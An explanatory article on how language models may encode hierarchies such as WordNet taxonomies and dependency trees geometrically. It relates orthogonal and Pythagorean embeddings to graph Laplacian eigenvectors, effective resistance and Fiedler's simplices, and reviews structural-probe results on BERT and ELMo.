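# How language models encode hierarchies and categories: orthogonal directions, simplices and the eigenvectors of trees

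## Trees, categories and the vectors of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It computes with vectors, lists of numbers that mark points in a space of many dimensions, and the positions of these points encode much of what the model has learned about words. Some of that knowledge is hierarchical. For example, a bird is an animal and an animal is an organism; in a sentence, a verb governs its subject and the subject governs its article. Researchers have found both kinds of hierarchy in the arrangement of the vectors, but they describe the arrangement in different ways, and it is not obvious which descriptions are incompatible.

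### From tokens to probabilities

The model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token's row in a large table, and that row is a vector called the token's embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as adding to a running total: attention blocks add information from earlier positions in the text, and feed-forward blocks add the output of a small network that works on one position at a time. The running total after any layer is a hidden activation. The embedding of "tree" is the same in every text, but the hidden activation at "tree" in a sentence about oaks differs from the one in a sentence about graph theory.

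At the far end stands a second table, with one unembedding vector for each token the model can produce next. The model takes the inner product of the last hidden activation with every unembedding vector, which means that it multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. The outcome is one score per token. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With h for the last hidden activation and u(y) for the unembedding vector of token y,

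P(y | text) = exp(h · u(y)) / Σ exp(h · u(z)),

where the sum runs over every token z in the vocabulary. If the only candidates were "bird", "fish" and "tree", with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

The ratio of two words' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding a vector v to the hidden activation therefore changes the log odds of "bird" against "fish" by v · (u(bird) − u(fish)). If this inner product is zero, the odds don't change. Most of the geometry discussed below gets its practical meaning from this relationship.

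Gemma-2B, a Google model that many of these studies use, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 dimensions. The word "embedding" has several meanings in this literature. Some papers use it for the last hidden activation (a "context embedding"), and mathematicians use it for any placement of a graph's nodes in a space.

### A fixed tree and a tree for every sentence

WordNet is a lexical database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. Its unit is the synset, a set of synonyms that stands for one meaning. For example, {board, plank} and {board, committee} are separate synsets. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) places one concept below another if speakers of English accept the sentence "An x is a (kind of) y". Maple lies below tree, and tree below plant. The lower concept inherits all the features of the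 higher one and adds at least one that sets it apart. This is a statement about meaning, but it suggests a geometric version, in which the lower concept's vector would be the higher concept's vector plus something new. Princeton no longer develops the database, but a maintained successor, Open English Wordnet (2025), released an edition on 31 December 2025.

WordNet fits a language model imperfectly for two reasons. First, its noun hierarchy is not strictly a tree, because some concepts have more than one parent. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, picked a single parent for each concept before measuring. Second, WordNet's nodes are meanings, whereas a model's vectors belong to tokens. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, therefore treat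 a concept as the set of tokens that fall under it, so the set for "mammal" includes "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". This works for concepts that single tokens can express but leaves out cases such as "Babe Ruth is a baseball player", which Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, give as a reason to study hidden activations as well.

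A dependency tree records grammar instead of meaning. Each word of a sentence hangs from the word that governs it, and the main verb is usually at the top. In "The bird watched the fish", both nouns hang from "watched", so the path from "bird" to "fish" takes two steps. In "The bird knew that the fish slept", "fish" hangs from "slept" and "slept" from "knew", so the path takes three. WordNet's hierarchy is the same for every sentence. An unembedding vector is fixed once training ends, so it could encode WordNet's hierarchy but not the grammar of a particular sentence. If a model represents dependency trees at all, it must do so in its hidden activations, which vary with the sentence.

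### Seven nodes

A small taxonomy from Nava and Wyart's paper will serve as an example throughout. Organism is at the top, with plant and animal below it. Flower and tree are below plant, and bird and fish are below animal. The taxonomy has seven nodes and six edges.

The tree distance between two nodes is the number of edges on the path between them. It is 2 from flower to tree, 3 from flower to animal, and 4 from flower to bird.

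To ask whether vectors reflect such a tree, one needs a record of their arrangement that ignores irrelevant detail. The Gram matrix is that record. It lists the inner products of all pairs of vectors in a set, and it fixes their geometry up to rotation or reflection about the origin. Let plant be (1, 0, 0), flower (1, 1, 0) and tree (1, 0, 1). Their Gram matrix is

| | plant | flower | tree |
|---|---|---|---|
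| plant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| flower | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| tree | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Squared distances follow from it directly. For flower and tree the squared distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2.

Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, if their inner product is zero. In the example, the step from plant to flower is (0, 1, 0), which is orthogonal to plant. Adding this step specifies that the plant is a flower without changing the plant component.

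A simplex is the shape that k + 1 points in general position span in k dimensions: a segment for two points, a triangle for three, a tetrahedron for four. It is regular if all the points are equally far apart. The two siblings flower and tree form a segment. If animal had four children, mammal, bird, reptile and fish, each one unit away from it in a direction perpendicular to the other three, they would be the corners of a regular tetrahedron, with a squared distance of 2 between any pair.

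An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the factor by which it does so is the eigenvalue. For example, the part of the Gram matrix for flower and tree has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It turns (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. An eigenvector of a Gram matrix assigns one number to each node. Here, (1, 1) gives flower and tree the same number and captures what they share, while (1, −1) gives them opposite numbers and captures what separates them. The eigenvalues add up to 4, the total squared length of the vectors for flower and tree, and the shared part accounts for three quarters of that total. The leading eigenvectors of a Gram matrix are the ones with the largest eigenvalues.

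All of this presupposes an inner product, and the choice of inner product determines which vectors are orthogonal. For example, suppose the unembedding vectors of a whole vocabulary are centred on zero, with standard deviations of 3 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and no correlation between the two. If "bird" is (3, 1) and "fish" is (3, −1), the angle between them is about 37 degrees. Whitening is a linear change of coordinates that turns the covariance matrix into the identity, so that the whole set of vectors has the same spread in every direction. Here it divides the first coordinate by 3, so "bird" becomes (1, 1) and "fish" becomes (1, −1), which are orthogonal.

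The model's behaviour is the same whether we measure the angle between the two unembedding vectors before whitening, when it is 37 degrees, or after, when it is 90. If the last hidden activation is (1, 2), the original vectors give scores of 5 and 1. The whitened vectors give the same scores if we compensate by multiplying the activation's first coordinate by 3, which gives (3, 2). Subtracting the mean from all unembedding vectors doesn't change the output probabilities either, because it shifts every score by the same amount and the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Park and colleagues therefore need a reason from outside the softmax to prefer the whitened angles. They argue that concepts that can vary independently, such as a person's sex and the language of the text, should be orthogonal, and they take whitening as an estimate of the coordinates in which this happens.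 This is a reasonable convention, but any claim that two concepts are orthogonal in a model is relative to some such convention.

The last tool is the graph Laplacian, which is computed from the tree alone, without a language model. It is the matrix L = D − A, where D has each node's number of neighbours on its diagonal and A has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes. The row for plant has a 3 in plant's own column, −1 in the columns of organism, flower and tree, and 0 elsewhere. Applied to a list of numbers, one for each node, L multiplies each node's number by its count of neighbours and subtracts the neighbours' numbers. For an eigenvector of L, the eigenvalue equals the sum of squared differences across all edges, divided by the sum of the squared entries. An eigenvector with a small eigenvalue is therefore smooth, meaning that its entries change little from a node to its neighbours. The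 interesting eigenvectors of a Laplacian are those with the smallest eigenvalues, whereas for a Gram matrix they are those with the largest.

For the organism tree, the eigenvalues are approximately 0, 0.27, 1, 1, 1.59, 3.73 and 4.41. The eigenvector for 0 has the same value at every node, so it does not distinguish them. The eigenvector for 0.27 has the value 1 at flower and tree, 0.73 at plant, 0 at organism, −0.73 at animal and −1 at bird and fish. Flower's only neighbour is plant, and the difference between their values is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, which equals the eigenvalue times flower's value of 1.

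### Where should the seven nodes go?

Suppose a model has a vector for each of the seven concepts. The table compares two ways these vectors might be arranged. In the orthogonal picture, organism is at the origin and each edge has its own direction. In the smooth picture, a node's coordinates are its entries in the three smoothest non-constant eigenvectors of the Laplacian.

| Node | Orthogonal picture | Smooth picture |
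|---|---|---|
| organism | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| plant | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.73, 0, 0) |
| animal | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (−0.73, 0, 0) |
| flower | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| tree | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
| bird | (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) | (−1, 0, 1) |
| fish | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, −1) |

Park and colleagues argue for an orthogonal arrangement, though they do not require equal lengths or a separate direction for every edge. Nava and Wyart predict and find coarse-to-fine splits of the smooth kind, but in the eigenvectors of Gram matrices rather than those of a Laplacian. One component separates plants from animals, and the next two separate flower from tree and bird from fish. Another proposal places the tree in hyperbolic space instead of flat space. Hyperbolic space is curved so that its volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much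 as the number of nodes grows with depth in a branching tree.

How much the orthogonal and smooth pictures conflict depends on how many eigenvectors one keeps and how one scales them. As the table presents them, however, they imply different ways to find a concept in a model and to steer the model, which means changing its output by adding a vector to its activations.

If the rows of the table are unembedding vectors, one can steer towards "animal" in the orthogonal picture by adding (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) to the last hidden activation. This raises the scores of "animal", "bird" and "fish" by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. Park and colleagues require a vector for "animal" to behave this way, making an animal more likely without favouring a mammal over a bird, since otherwise it would blend several concepts. In the smooth picture, the natural choice is to add (−1, 0, 0). This also leaves the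 odds of "bird" against "fish" unchanged, but it raises both their scores by 1 and the score of "animal" by only 0.73, and it lowers the scores of "flower" and "tree" by 1. One cannot steer towards animals here without steering away from plants, and doing so favours specific animals over the general word.

The accounts also imply different ways of finding concepts. On the orthogonal account, one would collect the tokens that belong to a category and look for a direction on which they all score alike and other tokens score near zero. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, build a method for images on this geometry, in which the difference between child and parent is orthogonal to the parent and the differences among siblings form a simplex. On the smooth account, one would compute principal components, the directions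 in which the vectors spread most, and read the hierarchy off them in order. But when an eigenvalue occurs twice, as 1 does in the organism tree, any mixture of its two eigenvectors is also an eigenvector. An analyst may well obtain a component that puts flower and bird on one side and tree and fish on the other, even though neither pair forms a category in the tree. In hyperbolic space, ordinary vector addition no longer moves a point along a shortest path, so both the search and the steering would need other operations.

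Whichever picture one chooses, it matters whether a vector is a linear probe, which reads a concept out of a hidden activation, or a steering vector, which one adds to the activation. Both are stored as lists of numbers, and researchers often use one as the other, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that they are different mathematical objects. If an invertible matrix M changes the coordinates of the hidden activations, a steering vector v becomes Mv, but a probe w must become the inverse transpose of M times w to give the same readings. In the whitening example above, the steering vector's first coordinate grows by a factor of 3 and the probe's shrinks by the same factor, so two vectors that were identical before the change point in different directions after it. Converting a probe into a steering vector requires choosing an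 inner product, and the angles between concepts depend on that choice.

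## How a tree fits into Euclidean space: results from before language models

Graph theory closely connects the orthogonal and smooth pictures of the organism tree, although they look like competing accounts. Keeping every eigenvector of the Laplacian and scaling each one correctly turns the smooth picture into the orthogonal one, up to a rotation or reflection and a shift of the origin. The derivation doesn't involve language models, and most of it is decades old.

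### Plain distance fails at the first branching

No branching tree can be placed in ordinary Euclidean space so that the distances between points equal the distances in the tree. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof. In the organism tree, plant has three neighbours: organism, flower and tree. Each would have to be at distance 1 from plant and at distance 2 from the other two. If two points are 2 apart, the only point at distance 1 from both is their midpoint. Plant would therefore be the midpoint between organism and flower, and also between organism and tree. Flower and tree would then be the same point, although their tree distance is 2. Every branching tree contains a node with at least three neighbours, so only chains fit.

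One remedy is to let some power p of the Euclidean distance equal the tree distance. Coenen and colleagues show that every power below 2 fails for a star, a tree in which one centre has k leaves, once k is large enough. With the centre at the origin, the leaves are k unit vectors. The squared length of their sum is k plus the inner products of all k(k − 1) ordered pairs. Since this can't be negative, the average inner product is at least −1/(k − 1), so some pair of leaves has a squared distance of at most 2 + 2/(k − 1). With p = 1.5, for example, any two leaves would need a distance of about 1.59, or a squared distance of 2.52, but among five leaves some pair has a squared distance of at most 2.5.

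The power 2 is thus the smallest that works for all trees. Larger powers also work, by a theorem Isaac Schoenberg published in 1937, but Coenen and colleagues know of no simple description of the resulting shapes.

### One direction for every edge

The embedding for p = 2 places the root at the origin and every other node one unit from its parent, in a direction perpendicular to the directions used for all other nodes. A path of m edges consists of m perpendicular unit steps, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between its ends is m. Coenen and colleagues call this a Pythagorean embedding and use it to explain how BERT, an early transformer model, represents syntax trees.

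The orthogonal picture in the previous section is a Pythagorean embedding of the organism tree. For example, flower and bird differ by 1 in each of four coordinates, so their squared distance is 4, the same as their tree distance. Distances determine a set of points up to rotation, reflection and shift, so all Pythagorean embeddings of this tree are the same up to those changes.

An exact embedding of n nodes takes n − 1 dimensions. A taxonomy of 10,000 concepts would need 9,999, far more than the 2,048 of Gemma-2B. An approximate embedding needs far fewer. Coenen and colleagues point out that random vectors in high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so each node can be placed a random step away from its parent. If the coordinates of each step are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d in d dimensions, the squared distance between nodes m edges apart has mean m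 and standard deviation m√(2/d). In 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 3 per cent of the mean. Each step can be chosen without reference to the other branches, which makes the geometry easy for a network to produce but also means that nearly perpendicular steps can arise by chance.

### Trees as electrical circuits

The link to the Laplacian comes from electrical networks. If every edge of a graph is a one-ohm resistor and a current of one ampere enters at node i and leaves at node j, the voltage between the two nodes is numerically equal to their effective resistance. Klein and Randić (1993), in *Resistance distance*, treated molecules as networks of this kind and used effective resistance to measure the distance between atoms.

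A tree has only one path from i to j, so all the current flows along it. Resistances in series add, so the effective resistance is the number of edges on the path, which is the tree distance.

The equality fails if the graph has cycles, because current can then divide among several routes. Gutman and Mohar (1996) note that the sum of all resistances in a molecule equals the sum of all path lengths exactly when the molecule has no rings. WordNet has cycles too. Suppose a concept has two parents, which share a parent of their own. The concept is two edges from its grandparent, but two routes of two ohms each connect them, so the effective resistance is only 1 ohm. What follows therefore applies to WordNet only after one picks a single parent for each concept, as Nava and Wyart did.

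Let v be the list of voltages at the nodes. With one-ohm resistors, the current from a node to a neighbour equals the difference between their voltages. The total current leaving a node is therefore its own voltage times its number of neighbours, minus the sum of the neighbours' voltages. This total is the node's entry in Lv, where L is the Laplacian, so Lv must be 1 at node i, −1 at node j and 0 everywhere else.

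To solve for v, one needs an inverse of L. A true inverse does not exist, because L turns any constant list into zeros. The pseudoinverse L⁺ does the job instead: it has the same eigenvectors as L, replaces each nonzero eigenvalue λ with 1/λ, and leaves the eigenvalue 0 as it is. Let zₖ be the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues λₖ, each scaled to length 1. The effective resistance v(i) − v(j) then comes to

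R(i, j) = Σ (zₖ(i) − zₖ(j))² / λₖ.

If node i has the coordinates zₖ(i)/√λₖ, one for each k, then the right-hand side is the squared Euclidean distance between the points for i and j, and so is R(i, j). Devriendt (2020) derives this for any connected graph in *Effective resistance is more than distance* and shows that the points are the corners of a simplex.

For a tree, R(i, j) is the tree distance. When each eigenvector is divided by the square root of its eigenvalue, the complete Laplacian embedding therefore has the same squared distances as the Pythagorean embedding, so the two are congruent.

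### Why the edges come out perpendicular

The edges of the tree therefore become perpendicular unit segments in the complete, scaled Laplacian embedding. We can also prove this directly using the incidence matrix B, which has a row for each edge and a column for each node. For instance, the row for the edge from animal to bird has a −1 under animal, a 1 under bird and zeros elsewhere. The Laplacian is L = BᵀB.

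Let S be the matrix whose columns are the positions of the nodes in the scaled embedding, so that their Gram matrix SᵀS is L⁺. The columns of SBᵀ are then the steps along the edges, from parent to child. Their Gram matrix is

P = B L⁺ Bᵀ.

If P is the identity matrix, every step has length 1 and any two steps are perpendicular. Since L⁺LL⁺ = L⁺, multiplying P by itself gives

P² = B L⁺ (BᵀB) L⁺ Bᵀ = B L⁺ L L⁺ Bᵀ = P.

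If P is invertible, we can cancel a factor of P from both sides, so P must be the identity. To show that P is invertible, we need to show that the steps are linearly independent. If some combination of the steps adds up to zero, then Bᵀ applied to the list of coefficients must give zero at every node, because S sends only constant lists to zero and every row of B sums to zero. A leaf belongs to a single edge, so the coefficient of that edge must be zero. We can then remove the leaf and repeat the argument with the smaller tree until no edges are left, which shows that all the coefficients are zero and the steps are independent.

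P also describes electrical current, and the lecture notes *Effective Resistance and Simple Random Walks* call it the transfer-current matrix. Up to sign, its entry for two edges e and f is the current that flows through f when one ampere enters at one end of e and leaves at the other. In the notes' example, 2/3 of the current flows through e and 1/3 flows through a detour made of two other edges. A tree has no detours, so all the current flows through e, and P has 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else.

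### Fiedler's simplices

Miroslav Fiedler arrived at the same geometry by studying simplices, the subject of his 1954 thesis. He later proved that every connected graph with n nodes corresponds to a particular simplex in n − 1 dimensions. In *The Simplex Geometry of Graphs* (2018), Devriendt and Van Mieghem collect his results, which they say network scientists had largely overlooked. They describe two simplices for each graph. The "original" simplex has Gram matrix L, and its corner i has coordinates zₖ(i)√λₖ. The "inverse" simplex has Gram matrix L⁺, and its corner i has coordinates zₖ(i)/√λₖ, so it is the same as the scaled Laplacian embedding.

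Fiedler focused on the angles between facets, the faces that contain all the corners of the simplex except one. In the inverse simplex, the facets opposite two nodes meet at an acute angle if an edge joins the nodes and at a right angle if none does. The organism tree has 21 pairs of nodes and six edges, so its inverse simplex has six acute angles and fifteen right angles.

A simplex with seven corners has at least six acute angles between its facets. Fiedler called a simplex that reaches the minimum, with all its other angles right, a right simplex. In a right simplex, the edges joining corners whose opposite facets meet at an acute angle form a tree, and any two of these edges are perpendicular. Fiedler (1998), in *Ultrametric Sets in Euclidean Point Spaces*, credits this theorem to his 1957 paper. He also observes that the squared distance between two corners equals their distance in the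 tree when each tree edge is weighted by its squared length. With edges of length 1, this is the Pythagorean embedding, which was used for BERT some sixty years after the 1957 paper.

The 1998 paper is mainly about what can be inferred from the leaves alone. The squared distances among flower, tree and bird are 2, 4 and 4, so the three points form an isosceles triangle whose base is no longer than its equal sides. A set is ultrametric if every three of its points form such a triangle, and the leaves of a tree are ultrametric whenever they all have the same depth. Fiedler also proves a converse, that every ultrametric set of two or more points in Euclidean space consists of the leaves of some tree with perpendicular edges. The inner nodes of that tree may need dimensions that the leaves don't span. If a model's vectors for "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" are ultrametric, they are therefore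 the leaves of some Pythagorean tree, but this doesn't show whether the model's vectors for "plant" and "animal" are at the tree's inner nodes.

Fiedler (1975) also proved a theorem about the signs of eigenvectors in *Eigenvectors of acyclic matrices*, and later applied it to right simplices. If an eigenvector of a tree's Laplacian has no zero entries, the number of edges whose two ends have opposite signs equals the number of eigenvalues smaller than the eigenvector's own. Smoother eigenvectors, which have smaller eigenvalues, therefore cut the tree in fewer places.

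Fiedler (2005), in *Matrices and Graphs in Euclidean Geometry*, restates this in terms of the simplex's shape. For the inverse simplex of a tree, the axes of the smallest-volume ellipsoid through the corners correspond to the Laplacian eigenvectors, and the squared length of each axis is proportional to 1/λ. The plane through the ellipsoid's centre perpendicular to its k-th longest axis cuts the tree in exactly k points, provided the plane misses all the corners.

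These axes are also the principal components of the points. Principal component analysis of a perfect Pythagorean embedding, with one point for every node, gives the Laplacian eigenvectors, smoothest first. Leading components that split a hierarchy from coarse to fine are therefore not evidence against perpendicular edges, because the same points can have both properties.

### The spectrum of the organism tree

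The organism tree is small enough that its eigenvectors can be found by hand. Some are nonzero only at a pair of siblings. If flower has the value 1, tree has −1 and every other node has 0, then L leaves the list unchanged, so the eigenvalue is 1. Assigning 1 to bird, −1 to fish and 0 to every other node gives a second eigenvector with the same eigenvalue.

In the remaining eigenvectors, siblings that are leaves have equal values. Suppose the plant side and the animal side have opposite values and organism has 0. Let flower and tree be 1 and plant be x. The equations at flower and plant are then 1 − x = λ and 3x − 2 = λx, which together give λ² − 4λ + 1 = 0, with solutions 2 ± √3, or 0.268 and 3.732. If instead the two sides have the same values, a similar calculation gives the eigenvalue 0 for the constant eigenvector and λ² − 6λ + 7 = 0 for the others, with solutions 3 ± √2, or 1.586 and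 4.414.

In the scaled embedding, each eigenvector contributes 1/λ to the variance, which here means the sum of the nodes' squared distances from their average. These contributions add up to 48/7, or about 6.86. The tree distances give a way to check this, because they equal the squared distances between pairs of nodes in the embedding. The 21 tree distances sum to 48, and dividing by the 7 nodes gives the same total.

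| Eigenvalue | Share of variance | What the eigenvector separates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.268 | 54% | the plant side from the animal side |
| 1 (twice) | 29% together | flower from tree; bird from fish |
| 1.586 | 9% | organism, plant and animal from the four leaves |
| 3.732 | 4% | plant, bird and fish from animal, flower and tree |
| 4.414 | 3% | plant and animal from all the other nodes |

Fiedler's count is easy to verify for the eigenvalue 1.586. Its eigenvector is −2.83 at organism, −0.59 at plant and animal, and 1 at the leaves, so the sign changes on the four edges that end at leaves. Four eigenvalues are smaller than 1.586: 0, 0.268, 1 and 1.

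The first three eigenvectors split the tree into branches, from coarse to fine, and account for 84 per cent of the variance. The fourth separates general concepts from specific ones. Smooth eigenvectors separate large branches where a tree has them, but a chain such as organism, animal, mammal and dog has none, so even its smoothest non-constant eigenvector separates the general from the specific. Devriendt and Van Mieghem calculate this eigenvector's entries for a chain of four nodes as 0.653, 0.271, −0.271 and −0.653, which puts the nodes in order.

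### Keeping only the first three eigenvectors

The smooth picture's table in the previous section used unscaled eigenvector entries. When scaled by 1/√λ, the first three eigenvectors place organism at (0, 0, 0), animal at (−0.63, 0, 0), bird at (−0.86, 0, 0.71) and fish at (−0.86, 0, −0.71). Plant, flower and tree have positive first coordinates.

The step from organism to animal is now (−0.63, 0, 0), and the step from animal to bird is (−0.23, 0, 0.71). The two steps are no longer perpendicular, because the angle between them is about 72 degrees (cosine 0.31). Bird is further from the plant side than animal is, so the step to bird goes partly in the same direction as the step to animal.

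The missing eigenvectors would have cancelled this overlap. In the inner product of the two steps, the eigenvector for 0.268 contributes 0.144 and the one for 3.732 contributes −0.144. Likewise, the eigenvector for 1.586 contributes 0.177 and the one for 4.414 contributes −0.177. The two sibling eigenvectors contribute nothing. As one adds eigenvectors in order, the cosine does not fall steadily:

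| Eigenvectors kept | Share of variance | Cosine of organism-to-animal with animal-to-bird |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 1 |
| 3 | 84% | 0.31 |
| 4 | 93% | 0.49 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.22 |
| 6 | 100% | 0 |

Five eigenvectors reproduce 97 per cent of the variance, but the angle between parent and child steps is about 77 degrees rather than 90. This angle depends heavily on the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, so a good overall fit is poor evidence that the steps are perpendicular.

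The steps from organism to plant and from organism to animal are perpendicular in the complete embedding, but they point in opposite directions when only three eigenvectors are kept. The difference between plant and animal, however, stays exactly perpendicular to the difference between bird and fish, because plant and animal differ only in the first coordinate and bird and fish only in the third. This depends on the symmetry of the example. If bird had a child, bird and fish would no longer be interchangeable, and the two differences would generally not stay perpendicular after truncation.

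Distances between leaves hardly change. With three eigenvectors, the squared distance from flower to tree is still 2, and the one from flower to bird is 3.94 instead of 4. The eigenvectors for 1.586 and 4.414 have the same value at all four leaves, so dropping them doesn't affect the distances between leaves. Nearly all of the loss is at the inner nodes. For example, the squared length of the step from organism to animal falls from 1 to 0.39. The truncated embedding would therefore be hard to distinguish from the complete one in an experiment that measured only the most specific words.

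### The effect of the weights

Keeping all six eigenvectors at length 1, instead of dividing them by √λ, puts every pair of nodes at a squared distance of 2, so the distances no longer depend on the tree. This happens because the seven eigenvectors, including the constant one, are perpendicular and of unit length, so using them as coordinates only rotates seven perpendicular unit vectors, one for each node. Dropping the constant eigenvector changes no distance. Without the division by √λ, any connected graph with seven nodes would give the same arrangement.

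In the original simplex of Devriendt and Van Mieghem, each eigenvector is multiplied by √λ instead of divided by it. This gives the most weight to the eigenvectors that vary most between neighbours, which pushes neighbours apart. The squared distance from plant to flower becomes 6, while flower and bird, four edges apart in the tree, have a squared distance of only 2.

The weights still matter when only the first three eigenvectors are kept. If these are left at length 1, the squared distance is 2 from flower to tree and 1.79 from flower to bird, so flower is closer to an animal than to another plant. Dividing each eigenvector by √λ makes flower closer to tree than to bird.

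The position of the origin also matters for some claims. The Laplacian embedding puts the average of the nodes at the origin, while the Pythagorean embedding puts the root there. Moving the origin does not change the angles between steps, but it does change the nodes' vectors. Hierarchical orthogonality therefore depends on the origin, because it requires the parent's vector to be perpendicular to the step from parent to child. With organism at the origin, the vector for animal is perpendicular to the step from animal to bird, but with the average at the origin, the angle is about 101 degrees, even in the complete embedding.

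The Laplacian itself is therefore compatible with perpendicular edges. The two pictures differ because one keeps only some of the eigenvectors and may weight them differently. Whether a trained model would favour the smoothest eigenvectors depends on how it learns, and can't be determined from graph theory alone.

### Where regular simplices come from

Regular simplices also follow from the spectrum. In a complete graph, an edge joins every pair of nodes. With n nodes, the Laplacian multiplies every entry of a list by n if the entries sum to zero, so all the nonzero eigenvalues equal n. Dividing by √n then shrinks every direction by the same factor, which gives a regular simplex with squared distances of 2/n. Devriendt and Van Mieghem explain this by symmetry, since all nodes of a complete graph are connected in the same way and all corners of the simplex must therefore be alike.

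The star is a better model of a category and its members. In the Pythagorean embedding of a star with animal at the centre, the leaves mammal, bird, reptile and fish form the regular tetrahedron from the previous section. More generally, the k leaves of a star form a regular simplex in k − 1 dimensions.

The nonzero eigenvalues of a star with k leaves are 1, which occurs k − 1 times, and k + 1. The eigenvectors for 1 are zero at the centre and separate the leaves from one another. The eigenvector for k + 1 has the same value at every leaf and separates them all from the centre. Dropping this eigenvector preserves the distances between the leaves, so they still form a regular simplex, but it moves the centre of the star to the centre of that simplex. For the four kinds of animal, the angle between the steps from animal to any two of its children grows from 90 to about 109 degrees. A regular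 simplex of siblings is therefore consistent with both arrangements, and the parent's position in the model is needed to distinguish them.

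## Syntax trees recovered as squared distances, 2019 to 2026

Dependency trees are a good place to look for perpendicular edges because every node is a word, and the model has a vector for each word. Researchers can therefore measure the inner nodes, where the complete and truncated Laplacian embeddings differ most. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) found that squared distances between word vectors approximate distances in the tree after a single linear change of coordinates. Researchers have since repeated the result on larger models, but the usual scores are weaker evidence for perpendicular edges than they appear.

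### The structural probe

Hidden activations encode much besides syntax, so the raw distances between them need not follow the tree. Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis was that some linear map B discards the irrelevant directions and rescales the others until the distances do follow it. If h(i) and h(j) are the activations of two words in a sentence, the probe predicts the tree distance

‖B(h(i) − h(j))‖².

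If B has k rows, it maps each activation to a point in k dimensions. Choosing B sets an inner product, as whitening does, but the choice of B depends on sentences that linguists have parsed.

Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In its tree, "chef" is one edge from "was", while "store" is four edges away, although "store" stands right beside "was" in the sentence. Gradient descent adjusts B to bring the predictions close to such distances. The language model itself stays fixed. For a sentence of n words with tree distances d(i, j), the loss is

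(1/n²) Σ | d(i, j) − ‖B(h(i) − h(j))‖² |,

where the sum runs over all pairs of words. Dividing by n² keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating. The total loss is the sum over all training sentences.

The predicted tree for a new sentence is the minimum spanning tree of its predicted distances, which is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n words with the smallest total distance. It can be found by starting at any word and repeatedly adding the shortest link from a connected word to an unconnected one. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of predicted links that are correct. The distance Spearman measures how well the rank order of the predicted distances matches that of the true ones. Hewitt and Manning compute it for each word, average over sentences of the same length, and then average over lengths from 5 to 50 words.

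Distances don't show which of two linked words governs the other. To recover this, Hewitt and Manning train a separate map under which the squared length of a word's vector approximates the word's depth, the number of edges between it and the root. The deeper word of a linked pair is then the dependent. In a Pythagorean embedding with the root at the origin, a node's squared length equals its depth, so a single map would give both distances and depths. Success with two separate maps doesn't show that such a map exists.

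### Results and baselines

Hewitt and Manning tested BERT and ELMo, an older model built from recurrent networks, on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank. Their baselines contain information useful for parsing but should not encode syntax trees. The simplest baseline links each word to the next. Another uses ELMo's layer 0, which represents each word without its context. A third averages the layer-0 vectors over the sentence, with weights that halve at each step away from the word being represented. The strongest baseline passes the layer-0 vectors through a recurrent layer with random weights.

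| Representation | Edges recovered (UUAS) | Distance Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo, layer 0 | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| Weighted average of layer 0 | 51.7% | 0.61 |
| Random recurrent layer | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 |

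ELMo's layer 1 scored 17 percentage points higher than the random recurrent layer. This is the cleanest comparison because the two layers have the same capacity and only ELMo's was trained. The depth probe identified the root of the sentence 90.1 per cent of the time on layer 16 of BERT-large, against 64.4 per cent on the random layer.

Hewitt and Manning also varied the number of rows in B. Parsing accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128 rows, although BERT-large's activations have 1,024 dimensions. The protocol has changed little since then, and *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still uses a map with 64 rows and the same kind of loss.

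### Why the square works

Hewitt and Manning found that the probe worked better when it matched squared rather than plain distances to the tree. They suggested, without settling why, that the gradients of the loss might be responsible. Coenen and colleagues gave the geometric explanation described in the previous section. Squared distances can match any tree, but plain distances cannot match one where a word has three neighbours, as the verb does in almost any sentence.

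This explains why the squared target is possible, but the two scores aren't enough to confirm that the model meets it. Taking the square root of every predicted distance doesn't change the order of the distances, so the minimum spanning tree and the rank correlation stay the same, as Hewitt and Manning note in their appendix. Evidence about the square has to come from the sizes of the distances.

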